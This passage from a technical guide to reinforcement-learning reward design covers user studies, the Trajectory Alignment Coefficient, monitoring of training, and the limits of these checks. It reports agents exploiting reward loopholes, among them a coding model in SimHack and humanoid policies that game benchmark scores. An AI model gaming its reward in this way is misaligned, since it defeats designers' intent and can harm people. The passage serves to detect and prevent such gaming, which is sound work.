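Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from a simple reward for not being hungry. Many also fitted their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues retested rewards from 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. With DDQN, one participant's discarded reward led to an average of 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 training attempts, compared with 1,031 for the one submitted.

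Changing the discount factor had a similar effect. The researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed during training, once with γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). The study covers only one small task, but it shows that a successful training run is weak evidence that a reward is sound.

For tasks this small, value iteration is a better check than a list of attempts, because it finds the best stall or loop without anyone having to think of it. A designer could simplify a robot task enough to check it this way, but the check would only find loopholes that exist in the simplified version.

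### Comparing a reward with human rankings

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to give each one a number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to calculate a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of attempts, and a program ranks the same attempts by their returns. The score is

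(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that both rank in the same order, and Q is the number that they rank in opposite orders. X counts pairs that only the reward ties, and Y counts pairs that only the person ties. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means that the two orders are reversed.

Suppose a person ranks four attempts from the brick example in this order: stacking, trying with a 40% chance of success, holding, and looping gently. The original reward orders two of the six pairs the same way as the person and four the opposite way, so it scores (2 − 4) / 6 = −0.33. The repaired reward orders five pairs the same way and ties holding with looping, so it scores 5 / √(6 × 5), or 0.91. Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged as long as the attempts in each pair start from the same distribution of states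 and never end.

In their user study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for the food-and-water task. They could see 12 attempts, ranked by the task's own performance measure instead of by an expert. They chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the alignment score, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the rankings. With the score, their reported mental workload fell from 3.19 to below 2 on a seven-point scale. The comparison leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the attempts.

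In a follow-up with a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. An expert had watched pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each. All participants could see what each clip would earn under their current weights, but only six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other group. With groups this small, the size of the gain is very uncertain. The work was still laborious with the score, as participants who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who didn't.

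How informative the score is depends on which attempts people rank, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend including very different kinds of behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the food-and-water task, scores based on 12 such attempts closely tracked scores based on 1,200. *PROF* (2025) checks how often expert demonstrations score higher than other recordings and noisy versions of the demonstrations, which requires no human rankings.

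A reward with a high score can also have a serious flaw. If a reward orders 99 of 100 pairs correctly but ranks a stall above success in the last one, it still scores 0.98. An agent searches for the behaviour with the highest return, so that single mistake may determine what it learns.

### What to record during training

Once training starts, the designer should track the success rate separately from the return. The return includes the stage rewards, so it can rise while the arm gets no closer to finishing the task. Knox recommends defining the task reward separately from the shaping reward and plotting the return with and without shaping. CARD also records the success rate, the length of attempts and the total from each part of the reward.

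Counting how many attempts reach each stage helps to locate the problem. Suppose an arm trains with the original brick reward, except that it can earn the lifting reward only once per attempt. The designer might see these results, each from 1,000 attempts:

| Point in training | Attempts with a lift | Tries at stacking | Successful stacks | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 200 | 100 | 10 | 0.80 |
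| Middle | 600 | 100 | 20 | 3.75 |
| Late | 950 | 20 | 6 | 6.59 |

The return rises eightfold while the overall success rate stays at or below 2%. The arm is getting better at stacking, since its success rate per try rises from 10% to 30%. But trying increases the expected return only when that rate is above 50%, so the arm tries less and less often. More training is unlikely to help, whereas lowering the 50% threshold would.

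A return that rises while the success rate stays flat can be a sign of a bad reward, but it isn't proof. An arm has to learn to lift the brick before it can stack it, so the success rate may stay near zero for a while. There is more reason for concern if nearly every attempt includes a lift but the arm still isn't trying to stack more often. If it lifts the brick several times per attempt, it may be repeating the lift to collect more reward. If it often tries to stack but rarely succeeds, it may be gripping the brick badly. If the return rises above that of the best full success the designer can construct, the arm has probably found a way to earn reward that the designer missed.

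Knox and colleagues suggest testing suspicious behaviour by editing a recorded attempt. The designer changes as little as possible to remove the behaviour, then estimates the return of both versions. If the worse version has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

These counts need a check of each stage that doesn't rely on the reward's own measurement. If the reward counts a flipped brick as lifted and the monitoring program uses the same height measurement, the program will also record a lift. A contact sensor in the fingers would give a more independent count.

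### What the checks miss

A list of attempts contains only behaviour that someone thought of. The brick table doesn't show that an arm might flip the brick, and a ranking of recorded attempts shows this only if one of them includes a flip. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes finding such gaps by searching for test environments in which the current reward may lead to bad behaviour. In simulations, this improved rewards more than testing in random environments or in ones that looked difficult. One environment that exposed a flaw was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the autonomous car crashed.

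Forecasts have a similar limit. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the training step at which at least half of a coding model's attempts will exploit a loophole. This step varies between repeated training runs, and the predicted median was off by 11.3% on average. But the method requires a detector for that loophole.

Errors in the success measure are harder to notice, because the success rate rises along with the return. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which language models write and revise rewards. Nine of the 67 policies trained for humanoid tasks scored above 75% on the benchmark's measure, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable scores on the walking and crawling tasks.

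The raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks that involve caring for a person and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. There were only two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper, and a low correlation doesn't show whether the raters or the scores are wrong, because people can't reliably judge speed or force from a video. In one care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The robot did poorly on the benchmark's separate score for human preferences, so a second measure of success can expose errors in the first.
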